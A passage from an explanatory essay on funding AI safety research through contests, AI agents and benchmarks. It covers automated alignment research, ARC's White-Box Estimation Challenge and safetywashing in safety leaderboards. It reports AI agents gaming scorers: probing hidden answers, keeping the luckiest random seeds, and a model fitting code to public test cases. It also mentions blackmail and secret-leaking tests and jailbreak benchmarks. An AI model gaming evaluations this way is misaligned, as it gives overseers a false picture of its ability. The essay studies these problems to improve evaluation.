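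The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000 in total.

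This comparison favours the agents. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, and the agents started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, which let them fit their methods to the test. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others trained a model many times with different random settings and kept the luckiest version. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

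The agents' methods did less well on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers but only 0.47 at judging computer code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Both scores are well above the roughly 0.2 that most of the hand-tuned methods scored. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's own training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it raised performance by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was poor and that a better one might work. This was one attempt with one method, so it doesn't show that agents' discoveries are useless in real products. But a funder that had paid $18,000 for a score of 0.97 would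 not yet have had anything a company could use.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The second study tested for this problem much more thoroughly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and comparing results.

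Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so an agent couldn't win by raising one easy score. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

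The top-scoring method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The selected methods improved the results for almost every behaviour and length of conversation. They also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, which is a reason for contest organisers to use several.

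The methods may have weakened the models' general abilities by too little for the researchers' checks to catch. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged those abilities, but with a few hundred test questions they could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Measured skill at following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of that may be chance, but a fall in all ten suggests a real loss.

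For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. They earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven behaviours, the agents produced a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

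That last comparison exaggerates the difference, because 85% is for the agents' best methods and 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. On deception, Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

Unlike the agents, the researchers also couldn't test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and agents. They also acknowledge that the agents' score is inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. People proposed only about four ideas per behaviour. If the scores of both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0.

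A large contest would be a fairer comparison for agents. On the same assumptions, the best of 600 entries would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Neither study compared agents with hundreds of people who could all run experiments and had a reason to win. Agents can also make more attempts, and each one costs very little.

In a test closer to real use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the researchers' alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released version. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 result, but the researchers used Petri both to guide the agent and to score its work, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further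 training on other tasks.

### Fewer contestants or more

The main argument for replacing contestants with AI agents is cost. An agent in the second study cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, or about $6 for each of their 150 attempts. That figure excludes computing for the experiments and the researchers' work on the tests, but it is far below the $50,000 per attempt in the earlier backdoor example. When attempts cost so little, a funder hardly needs a contest to screen out hopeless ideas.

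AI agents can replace some red teamers. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's researchers describe an automated attacker that did better than the human-written attacks from a 2025 Gray Swan contest, though they caution that the attacker isn't better than people at everything.

The second study leaves it unclear whether variety is a reason to keep human contestants. In that study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against flattery used the same published technique. When the researchers accepted only unusual proposals, the winning method did much better in Petri's conversations on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Within about 20 attempts, five agents given different human ideas were exploring no more widely than agents that had shared one idea.

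The two studies differ on whether people should choose the agents' research directions. In the first, agents did much better when each started from a different direction, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter, called proposing directions the only meaningful human role left in that research. In the second, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The second study used later, more capable agents that began by surveying earlier research, which may explain the difference.

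Parameter Golf supports the opposite view, that agents bring more people in. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents. Entrants to the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge also mentioned using them. According to OpenAI, agents let people set up experiments faster, understand unfamiliar code and try speculative ideas that would once have taken too long. Capable outsiders who lack programming experience could benefit most.

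But more entries are not always better. Many made small changes to the current leaders' work. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually high score, other people's agents sometimes copied it. OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days, and had to build an AI tool to decide which ones its staff should examine. If this happened in the backdoor contest, scoring each detector would still take almost no work, but checking whether it followed the rules would take more.

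Agents also make it harder to tell who is talented. A high rank used to be good evidence that someone could do the work, but now it may show only that they paid for more agent time. Gray Swan requires a person to direct every agent in its contest and bans entrants who ignore an agent that misbehaves. These rules are for safety, but someone who wins under them has at least shown that they can supervise an agent.

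Both studies also depended on people to make the tests. Wen and colleagues worked hard to remove shortcuts from theirs, but agents still found some. They concluded that designing good tests is becoming the main obstacle in this kind of research. A funder might therefore get more from a judged prize for new tests, like SafeBench, than from a contest for methods that raise scores on old ones.

Neither study suggests that agents could replace a person working on a theory of corrigibility. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence. For open-ended research, a funder still has to find good people and decide whom to trust.

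For a problem with a good score, our foundation could use both agents and a contest. It could spend $20,000 of its $500,000 on agents, publish the best detector they find, and offer the rest to anyone who beats it by a clear margin on new hidden models. Entrants would have the same agents, so to win they would have to contribute something the foundation couldn't simply buy.

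## Whether methods that win on the score work outside it

A backdoor detector that wins our foundation's competition can still fail outside it in two ways. The team may have fitted it to the particular models in the test, so it does worse on new models built the same way. Or it may work on every model the foundation builds but miss the backdoors real attackers plant, because attackers use a different kind of trigger. Retesting the detector on new hidden models would reveal only the first problem.

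### Fitting the test items

The best evidence on the first problem comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants can usually submit many times, and each time they see their score on one part of the hidden test data. Kaggle awards prizes based on their scores on another part, and entrants don't see those scores until the contest ends. A team that had only learned the quirks of the first part would do worse on the second.

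In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. In most contests the two were surprisingly close, even though teams had repeatedly adjusted their methods to the public score. The exceptions tended to have small test sets, or public and final parts that were not a random split of the same data.

Luck affects scores less on a larger test. If 1,000 entries would each be right 90% of the time in the long run, the luckiest will score about 98% on a test of 100 items but only about 91% on a test of 10,000.

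These results date from years when Kaggle's entrants were mostly people, and Kaggle limited how often they could submit each day. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no such limit, and some of them exploited that. But an organiser can easily limit submissions and, with little more effort, add a final test on unseen items. Both measures should restrain agents as well as people.

### Defences that the attackers could not see

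The second problem undermined the results of a contest on defending image classifiers, which Google Brain researchers ran at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2017. Some teams wrote programs that altered photographs slightly, to fool a classifier while leaving the object recognisable to a person. Other teams built classifiers meant to withstand these attacks. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences and counted correct answers. The winning team, from Tsinghua University, cleaned each image with a trained filter and got about 95% right. The runner-up resized and padded each image at random and got about 92%.

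The attacking teams had to write their programs without seeing the defences. Within a year, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked the runner-up's method with full knowledge of how it worked, and Athalye and Carlini did the same to the winner's. In both cases accuracy fell to zero. A second round with new photographs would not have exposed the weakness, because finding it required an attacker who studied the defence first, as a determined attacker would.

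Weak testing has continued since that contest. In 2025 researchers took a dozen published defences for language models, designed attacks specifically for each one, and broke most of them. The inventors had often reported that almost no attacks got through. Most of those defences came from ordinary research papers, so a funder can't avoid weak tests just by giving grants. A contest organiser can at least pay a second group to study and attack the winning entries.

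Sponsors face a harder decision when they want understanding but can only score accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced this problem in 2026 and changed its contest while it was still running.

### The average output of a random network

ARC eventually wants to answer questions such as whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in an unusual situation. ARC argues that running the system on many inputs may not answer this, because a highly intelligent system may not fall for a staged temptation. Even a system that isn't hiding anything can fail too rarely for testing to catch. If it misbehaves on one input in a million, a test on 65,000 random inputs will miss the problem about 94% of the time.

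ARC therefore wants to work out what a network does from its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, using methods it calls white-box or mechanistic. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. Nobody has good white-box methods for trained networks, even tiny ones. ARC is betting that researchers can first learn to handle networks with random weights, then adapt the methods to each step of training.

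The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC opened in May 2026, covers only random networks. ARC ran it with AIcrowd, a company that hosts technical contests. The input x is a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and replaces every negative result with zero. With W₁, W₂ and so on for the matrices, the layers' outputs are

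h₁ = max(W₁x, 0), h₂ = max(W₂h₁, 0), h₃ = max(W₃h₂, 0), …

The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Entrants had to write programs that estimated the average of each of the 256 final outputs over all possible inputs, given the network's weights and a fixed computing budget.

A single neuron in the first layer shows why the weights might help. It computes z, a weighted sum of the inputs, and outputs max(z, 0). Because the inputs follow a bell curve, z does too, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average output is then exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, σ is 1 and the average is about 0.40. Estimating the average by running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06σ, and making that error ten times smaller would take 10,000 inputs.

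The formula stops being exact in the second layer, because that layer's inputs are never negative and so don't follow a bell curve. Take a neuron that subtracts one first-layer output from another, where the two are independent and σ is 1 for both. The difference has a mean of 0 and a spread of about 0.83, so the formula gives an average of 0.33, while the true average is 0.28. The formula is much more accurate for a neuron with 256 inputs, since a sum of many independent numbers is close to a bell curve even when the individual numbers aren't. Some error remains, though, and carries into later layers.

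Besides the mean and spread, ARC's own methods track how neurons vary together and how lopsided their distributions are (the third cumulant), which reduces the error. These methods had already beaten sampling in wide networks, but they became worse as networks got deeper.

### How the score worked

The score was the average squared error multiplied by the share of the budget a program used, and lower was better. Using less than a tenth of the budget did not lower the score further, and if a program went over budget, its answer was replaced with zeros. The budget was enough to run a network about 65,000 times. The organisers computed the reference answers with roughly 15,000 times as much sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

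Under this rule, running the network more times doesn't improve a sampling program's score once the program uses more than a tenth of the compute budget. Suppose it runs the network N times, using c units of compute per run out of a budget of B. Its squared error is V/N, where V measures how much the outputs vary. Its score is (V/N) × (cN/B) = Vc/B, which doesn't depend on N. Above that threshold, the entrant can improve the score only by choosing inputs more cleverly or using less compute per run.

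AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

### Why sampling did best in Phase 1

ARC had strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. The warm-up round, with only eight layers, seemed to support this, since the leading entries appeared to build on ARC's white-box method. ARC then quadrupled the depth, knowing that its method struggled at greater depth and hoping somebody would find a better one.

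The fullest public account of what happened is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 and used a language model to help digest what entrants had published on the contest's forum. The survey gives one participant's view and leaves out most of the strongest entries. Its first version cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public explanation.

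In a 32-layer network, errors in the white-box methods pass through many layers. According to the same survey, the gain from ARC's third-cumulant method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest that a simple white-box method and plain sampling had nearly equal errors at the Phase 1 shape, with a ratio of 1.04 and a margin from 0.75 to 1.38. The contest therefore depended on which of the two methods could be improved more.

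Sampling turned out to have more room for improvement. Doubling every number in x doubles the network's output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and average only over its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 directions, which a construction from coding theory spreads very evenly. Others skipped neurons that almost never fire, or multiplied matrices with fewer operations.

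The scores below are in ten-millionths, and lower is better. Plain sampling scored 6.5. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported that an entry using the evenly spread directions scored 1.55, about four times better. A later entry by Team Puffi, which also used white-box estimates to correct the samples, scored 0.91.

Team Puffi entered a second method, which developed ARC's approach and used no sampling. It scored 16.5, 18 times worse than the team's other entry. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team admitted that the score was poor but said it had wanted to put real effort into the mechanistic side. In one of the team's comparisons, the method's error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-cumulant method. ARC was looking for this sort of progress, but it counted for almost nothing on the leaderboard.

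Another entrant tested whether white-box methods could have caught up. They took a program that tracked means and how neurons vary together, and replaced its estimates with the true values at every layer. No real entry could have had those values, and even with them the program would have come about fifth. The result covers only programs that track those quantities, but it suggests that most white-box entrants could not have won Phase 1 by making their estimates more accurate.

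### Theorems about the wrong method

The work on sampling did produce knowledge. An entrant called kaileh57 proved that, by a standard measure of error, no fixed set of the same size or smaller could improve on the 66,048 directions by more than about 0.02%, as long as no direction had a negative weight. Another, ely2sh, noticed that a common version of the set lacked one of its 129 groups of directions, and that restoring it gained less than 1%. This led ely2sh to prove that the set works because its groups are as different from one another as geometry allows.

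Both theorems describe idealised networks of unlimited width, and neither covers programs that select their directions based on the weights. The highest-ranked entry left at the end of Phase 1 had about one-fifth the error of the fixed set, but its creator had not explained how it achieved this.

The clearest mathematical results of Phase 1 were about how to sample, which could reasonably disappoint ARC. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that ARC's researchers had said at a July town hall that they found the variety of sampling methods less interesting. They still expected white-box methods to win in the long run, and planned to build a strong sampling program themselves as something to beat.

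### Cheating, and a good deal of plumbing

The organisers were well prepared for entrants who fitted their methods to the test items. They scored every submission on 50 public networks, which counted towards the public ranking, and 50 private ones, which did not. One entrant noticed a program that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but the same amount on every private one, which would be very unlikely by chance. The organisers told marius_binner in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that they would run each team's chosen entries on newly generated networks and award the prizes on those results alone.

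The public networks were also unusually easy. A random draw would give an average difficulty that low only about once in 500 tries. Anyone who had tuned a program to the public networks would have prepared for an easier test than the final one.

For weeks, two entries near the top had scores of about 0.015 and 0.001. The lower score was nearly a thousand times better than that of the best documented method, and other entrants argued that no known technique could be so accurate. When AIcrowd recomputed the ranking in August, both entries disappeared, and one of the two entrants behind them reappeared in the middle with an ordinary score of 1.34. jamesrahenry could find no technical explanation from the organisers, so it isn't clear whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or something else.

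Computing use was harder to police than accuracy. The organisers counted operations with their own software, and ARC had warned at the start that entrants could hack it. One entrant found a kind of matrix multiplication for which the software counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the computing the entrant could use within the budget. The entrant used the trick to reach eleventh place, then reported it and declared the score invalid.

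Entrants also put much legitimate effort into adapting to the counting rules. In Phase 1, programs could calculate outside the counting software, but the organisers weighted that time heavily. In one carefully studied entry, it made up 0.4% of the total time but 12% of the usage counted against the entry. Reducing it improved the score without teaching anyone about neural networks.

### What ARC changed

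For Phase 2, ARC made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. ARC said this was to make white-box methods more competitive. Width helps because each neuron adds up more inputs, which brings the distribution of the sum closer to a bell curve. Reducing depth helps because errors have fewer layers in which to build up. Sampling gains no such advantage, and the budget again allowed about 65,000 runs.

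The organisers also banned all calculation outside the counting software, including precompiled code, though programs could use up to 0.4 seconds of uncounted time per network for bookkeeping. The organisers cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10. Automated checks, AI agents and, where necessary, people looked for violations.

From the beginning, ARC had also planned a separate prize for the method that most improved its understanding of white-box estimation, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC said it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, performance tricks and indecipherable code. A clever sampling method could still win if it relied on an interesting observation about the network's structure.

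The scored contest also had a judged prize for ideas, with only a fifth of the main prize money in each phase. ARC planned to review about ten of the highest-scoring submissions for it, possibly more. Most white-box methods ranked far down in Phase 1, so they were at a disadvantage even for the prize meant to encourage them. ARC could have fixed this by reading the best entries that used no sampling, wherever they ranked.

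The new shape had an immediate effect. In late August, an early entry described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) scored 3.0 by combining a white-box estimate with sampling in a ratio of three to one. Two weeks later, 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth, had reached 0.054 without sampling. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, puts plain sampling at about 12 on the same networks, more than 200 times worse. Among the documented entries, the refinements of Phase 1 had improved sampling about sevenfold at best. If they worked as well here, sampling would still be about 30 times worse.

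A sceptic might say that ARC changed the network shape to one where its favourite theory was bound to win, and the objection has some merit. ARC's simple example program, which tracks only means and how neurons vary together, already beat plain sampling by a factor of three at the new shape. Phase 2 therefore can't show that white-box methods are better in general, and the problem of 32 narrow layers remains unsolved.

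But the Phase 1 shape was not obviously more realistic than the Phase 2 shape. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a width-to-depth ratio of 128. The ratio was 8 for the Phase 1 networks and 64 for the Phase 2 networks. The comparison is rough because language models have a different design and trained weights, but it gives ARC a reason for the change besides wanting to win.

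### What one strong entry added

The entry by 504aldo is documented unusually well, so readers can separate its new ideas from tuning. ARC's example program scored 3.9 in Phase 2, and 504aldo's final score was 73 times better. Most of that improvement came from an idea ARC already had, adding the third cumulant, which made the squared error about 88 times smaller. ARC's published algorithm for this would have needed 3.7 times the whole budget, but 504aldo rearranged the calculation and fitted a simplified version into half the budget.

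Tracking a fourth property of the distributions would have improved accuracy further but taken too much computation. Instead, the program used a new method to rebuild most of the information it needed from quantities it was already tracking, using a single number for each layer. This halved the error with no extra computation, though nobody has explained why it works.

After one more small improvement, accuracy stopped improving and the rest of the gain came from reducing computation. Some of that reduction relied on a real observation about the network, that contributions from early layers become simpler as they pass through it and need less detail. The last four versions improved the score by another 31% by doing the same calculations with fewer multiplications and reusing memory so that the bookkeeping would fit into the free 0.4 seconds. ARC's new rules had turned entrants towards the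 right kind of method, but entrants still spent a good part of their time lowering their measured computation.

The entrant, 504aldo, then published the code and a list of 25 failed ideas more than a month before the deadline. This openness came in a contest, although grants should make it easier. Other people soon submitted the code unchanged, and some improved its score by 7% to 22%. The leaders mostly kept their methods to themselves, as contest leaders tend to. They were getting slightly better accuracy at about 60% of the cost, and 504aldo did not know how. ARC had also foreseen this secrecy, so a team has to release its code under an open-source licence to collect a prize. If it refuses, the money goes to the next team.

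### Entries written by language models

Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. Nearly all the late reports from Phase 1 disclosed a similar arrangement, and one entrant named Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. The entrant who submitted an 82-page report had used billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) and never edited a line of code by hand.

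ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, and this was one of its reasons for holding the contest. Some of its core problems had recently become measurable, and it wanted to see how far models could get by raising a score. It was unsure whether it would learn anything general from programs that a model had mostly written, so its guidelines for the ideas prize asked entrants to label any model-written explanation they had not checked.

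The results so far give reasons for both hope and doubt. Language models helped a lone entrant test dozens of ideas in a few weeks, and may have helped others prove theorems. They also produced programs that nobody understood. One team trained a network to track the distributions and designed it around a sophisticated mechanism that took up 61% of the computation. When the team later removed the mechanism, the answers barely changed. Another entrant used a second model to check GPT-5.5's work and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test cases.

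Language models may also have narrowed the range of methods that entrants tried. At least four teams built the complete set of 66,048 directions. The 82-page report raises the possibility that so many entrants arrived at similar methods because they were consulting similar models. AI agents showed the same lack of variety in earlier experiments. This lack of variety would weaken the case for holding a contest, since the sponsor is paying for many different attempts.

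### Whether the score misled or informed

Phase 1 is good evidence for the critics of contests. ARC asked for accuracy because it could measure it, and hundreds of people achieved it with methods ARC cared little about. If the final ranking resembled the public one, most of the $40,000 in score prizes for Phase 1 will go to methods based on sampling. Those entrants did nothing wrong, since the rules allowed any method and ARC itself had said that in the end people should use whatever works best.

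The other reading is that ARC learned something it needed to know. It had believed that white-box methods should win, and Phase 1 produced a strong, public counterexample at one network shape. ARC staff who preferred white-box methods might not have spent a summer making sampling as good as possible. Entrants also measured the depth at which white-box methods stop beating sampling. In jamesrahenry's tests, that depth rose from about 24 layers or fewer at a width of 64 to 48 or more at a width of 1,024.

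The second reading fits the whole contest better, mainly because of Phase 2. ARC could redirect the entrants because it had split the contest into phases and said in advance that the networks would change. This avoids much of the unfairness of altering a task after teams have spent their own money on it. Our foundation could do the same by putting $100,000 into a first round, learning how the best detectors work, and then planting different triggers in a second round worth the remaining $400,000.

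The correction cost little money but took a lot of attention. ARC's researchers had to recognise that the winning methods were the wrong kind, and AIcrowd had to rewrite its rules and keep repairing its software. Phase 2 was due to close on 19 September but closed on 17 October. A donor who offered a prize and left the contest unsupervised would probably have received an excellent sampling program, not the kind of method ARC wanted.

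How much ARC gained is still uncertain. The winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026, but neither the final results nor ARC's assessment of what it learned seems to have been published by early December. The organisers have promised a report on the ranking and the methods, and planned a workshop at NeurIPS for 11 and 12 December. For now, the evidence for Phase 2 is a public ranking from before the deadline and reports from a few entrants.

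Even complete success in Phase 2 would fall well short of ARC's aim. The outputs in Phase 2 average a little over 0.5, and 504aldo's program is very accurate, typically off by about 0.00015. But a behaviour that added 1 to an output on one input in a million would shift the average by only 0.000001, far too little for the program to detect. ARC would also need methods that work on trained weights, which have structure that random ones lack. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, methods that scored well sometimes failed after a smaller change of setting than this.

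## Whether public leaderboards measure safety or advertise it

ARC's researchers knew their subject well enough to see that high scores were going to the wrong kind of method, but most readers of a public leaderboard can't tell when this happens. Someone who learns that a model ranks first for safety usually doesn't know what the test measures, how many versions the company tried or which results it left out.

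A leaderboard can mislead people even if every number on it is correct. Safety scores may rise only because models have become more capable. A company may publish only its flattering results, or customers may assume that a model that ranks first on one narrow test is safe overall. Contests that leave behind a public benchmark add to the problem, because companies can keep quoting scores on it for years.

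### Safety scores that rise with capability

In 2024 a group mostly from the Center for AI Safety tested how far safety benchmarks measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then gave each model a single capability score:

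capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The z's are the model's rescaled scores, and the w's are weights whose squares add up to 1. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, which chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the table, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. For 27 base models, which had no chat training, it captured 78%.

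They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a safety test, four of them differ by one place. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

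Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral wrongs | 0.82 |
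| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
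| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability. On several others, more capable models did worse. Results on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests behaviour, suggest that knowledge of what is right improves with capability more reliably than behaviour does. But Ren and colleagues warned against relying on such distinctions without measuring how each benchmark correlates with capability.

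A leaderboard result sometimes depends on the scoring formula. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, 70% of them are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time but always assigns 100% confidence. It is overconfident but gets a much better score of 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a formula that measures only calibration error.

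This flaw does less harm in a contest than on a leaderboard. If every entrant must improve the calibration of the same model, the Brier score can be a fair way to compare their methods. The backdoor contest is similarly protected because every detector examines the same hidden models, although a team might still gain an advantage by using a more capable AI in its detector.

### The proposed remedy

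Ren and colleagues wanted every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation to model capability. They asked designers to look for properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable, and asked developers to claim safety progress only when safety had improved more than capability gains would explain.

Ren and colleagues doubted that instructions for using a benchmark properly would be enough. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that a model can answer just by understanding the accompanying story. The test's creators meant these as a comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

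*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which the Center for AI Safety helped create, separates honesty from accuracy. It tests whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise appears to believe, so a model doesn't get credit just for knowing more facts. In the forum post announcing the benchmark, its creators were confident that honesty did not improve with scale, but they were not confident that it got worse.

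### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study were far weaker than today's. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other tests of the same property. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

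Most bias tests had looked fairly independent of capability in 2024, but the new study gives more reason to worry about them. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that this accuracy score was often the only bias result companies reported when they released a model.

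The scoring method also affected rankings. Two benchmarks that both used an AI model as the judge tended to agree more than two benchmarks meant to test the same thing. A developer could therefore rise on several safety leaderboards at once by learning what AI judges score highly.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it can't complete the task. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the same model wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records as unsafe.

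A program could score respectably on R-Judge without reading the records. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

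Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and safety. In tests of whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 when the group was enlarged to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the group grew. The margins of error are so wide that chance could explain both changes. The 2024 study had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

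The later work supports the warning that a safety benchmark may largely measure capability, but the correlations change with the models tested, so it doesn't support a fixed list of good and bad benchmarks. The 2024 figures are also imprecise, because with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.6.

### What a correlation can't settle

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. People need truthful medical advice whether it comes from a safety technique or a bigger model. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on something else if a property will probably improve anyway. That is sensible advice for spending extra money, but the improvement may come too slowly. If 1% of a model's medical answers were dangerous and each new generation halved that rate, it would take seven generations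 to get below one in 10,000.

A low correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't make a benchmark valid, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. If the organisers assigned safety scores at random, the correlation would be close to zero. A high correlation also doesn't always give companies something to advertise. If every model scored between 71% and 73%, the ranking could match capability perfectly, but no company would have an impressive result to announce.

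Subtracting the effect of capability from every safety score would also be a mistake. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design weapons and GPT-2 couldn't. An adjusted score would hide this danger, which comes from the extra capability itself.

Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to machine-learning safety research. Their results suggest that verbal arguments poorly predict which benchmarks will correlate with capability. But correlations between benchmarks can't show that a theory with no benchmark is worthless, so the results are a weak reason to stop giving grants to theorists.

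### Publishing only the best score

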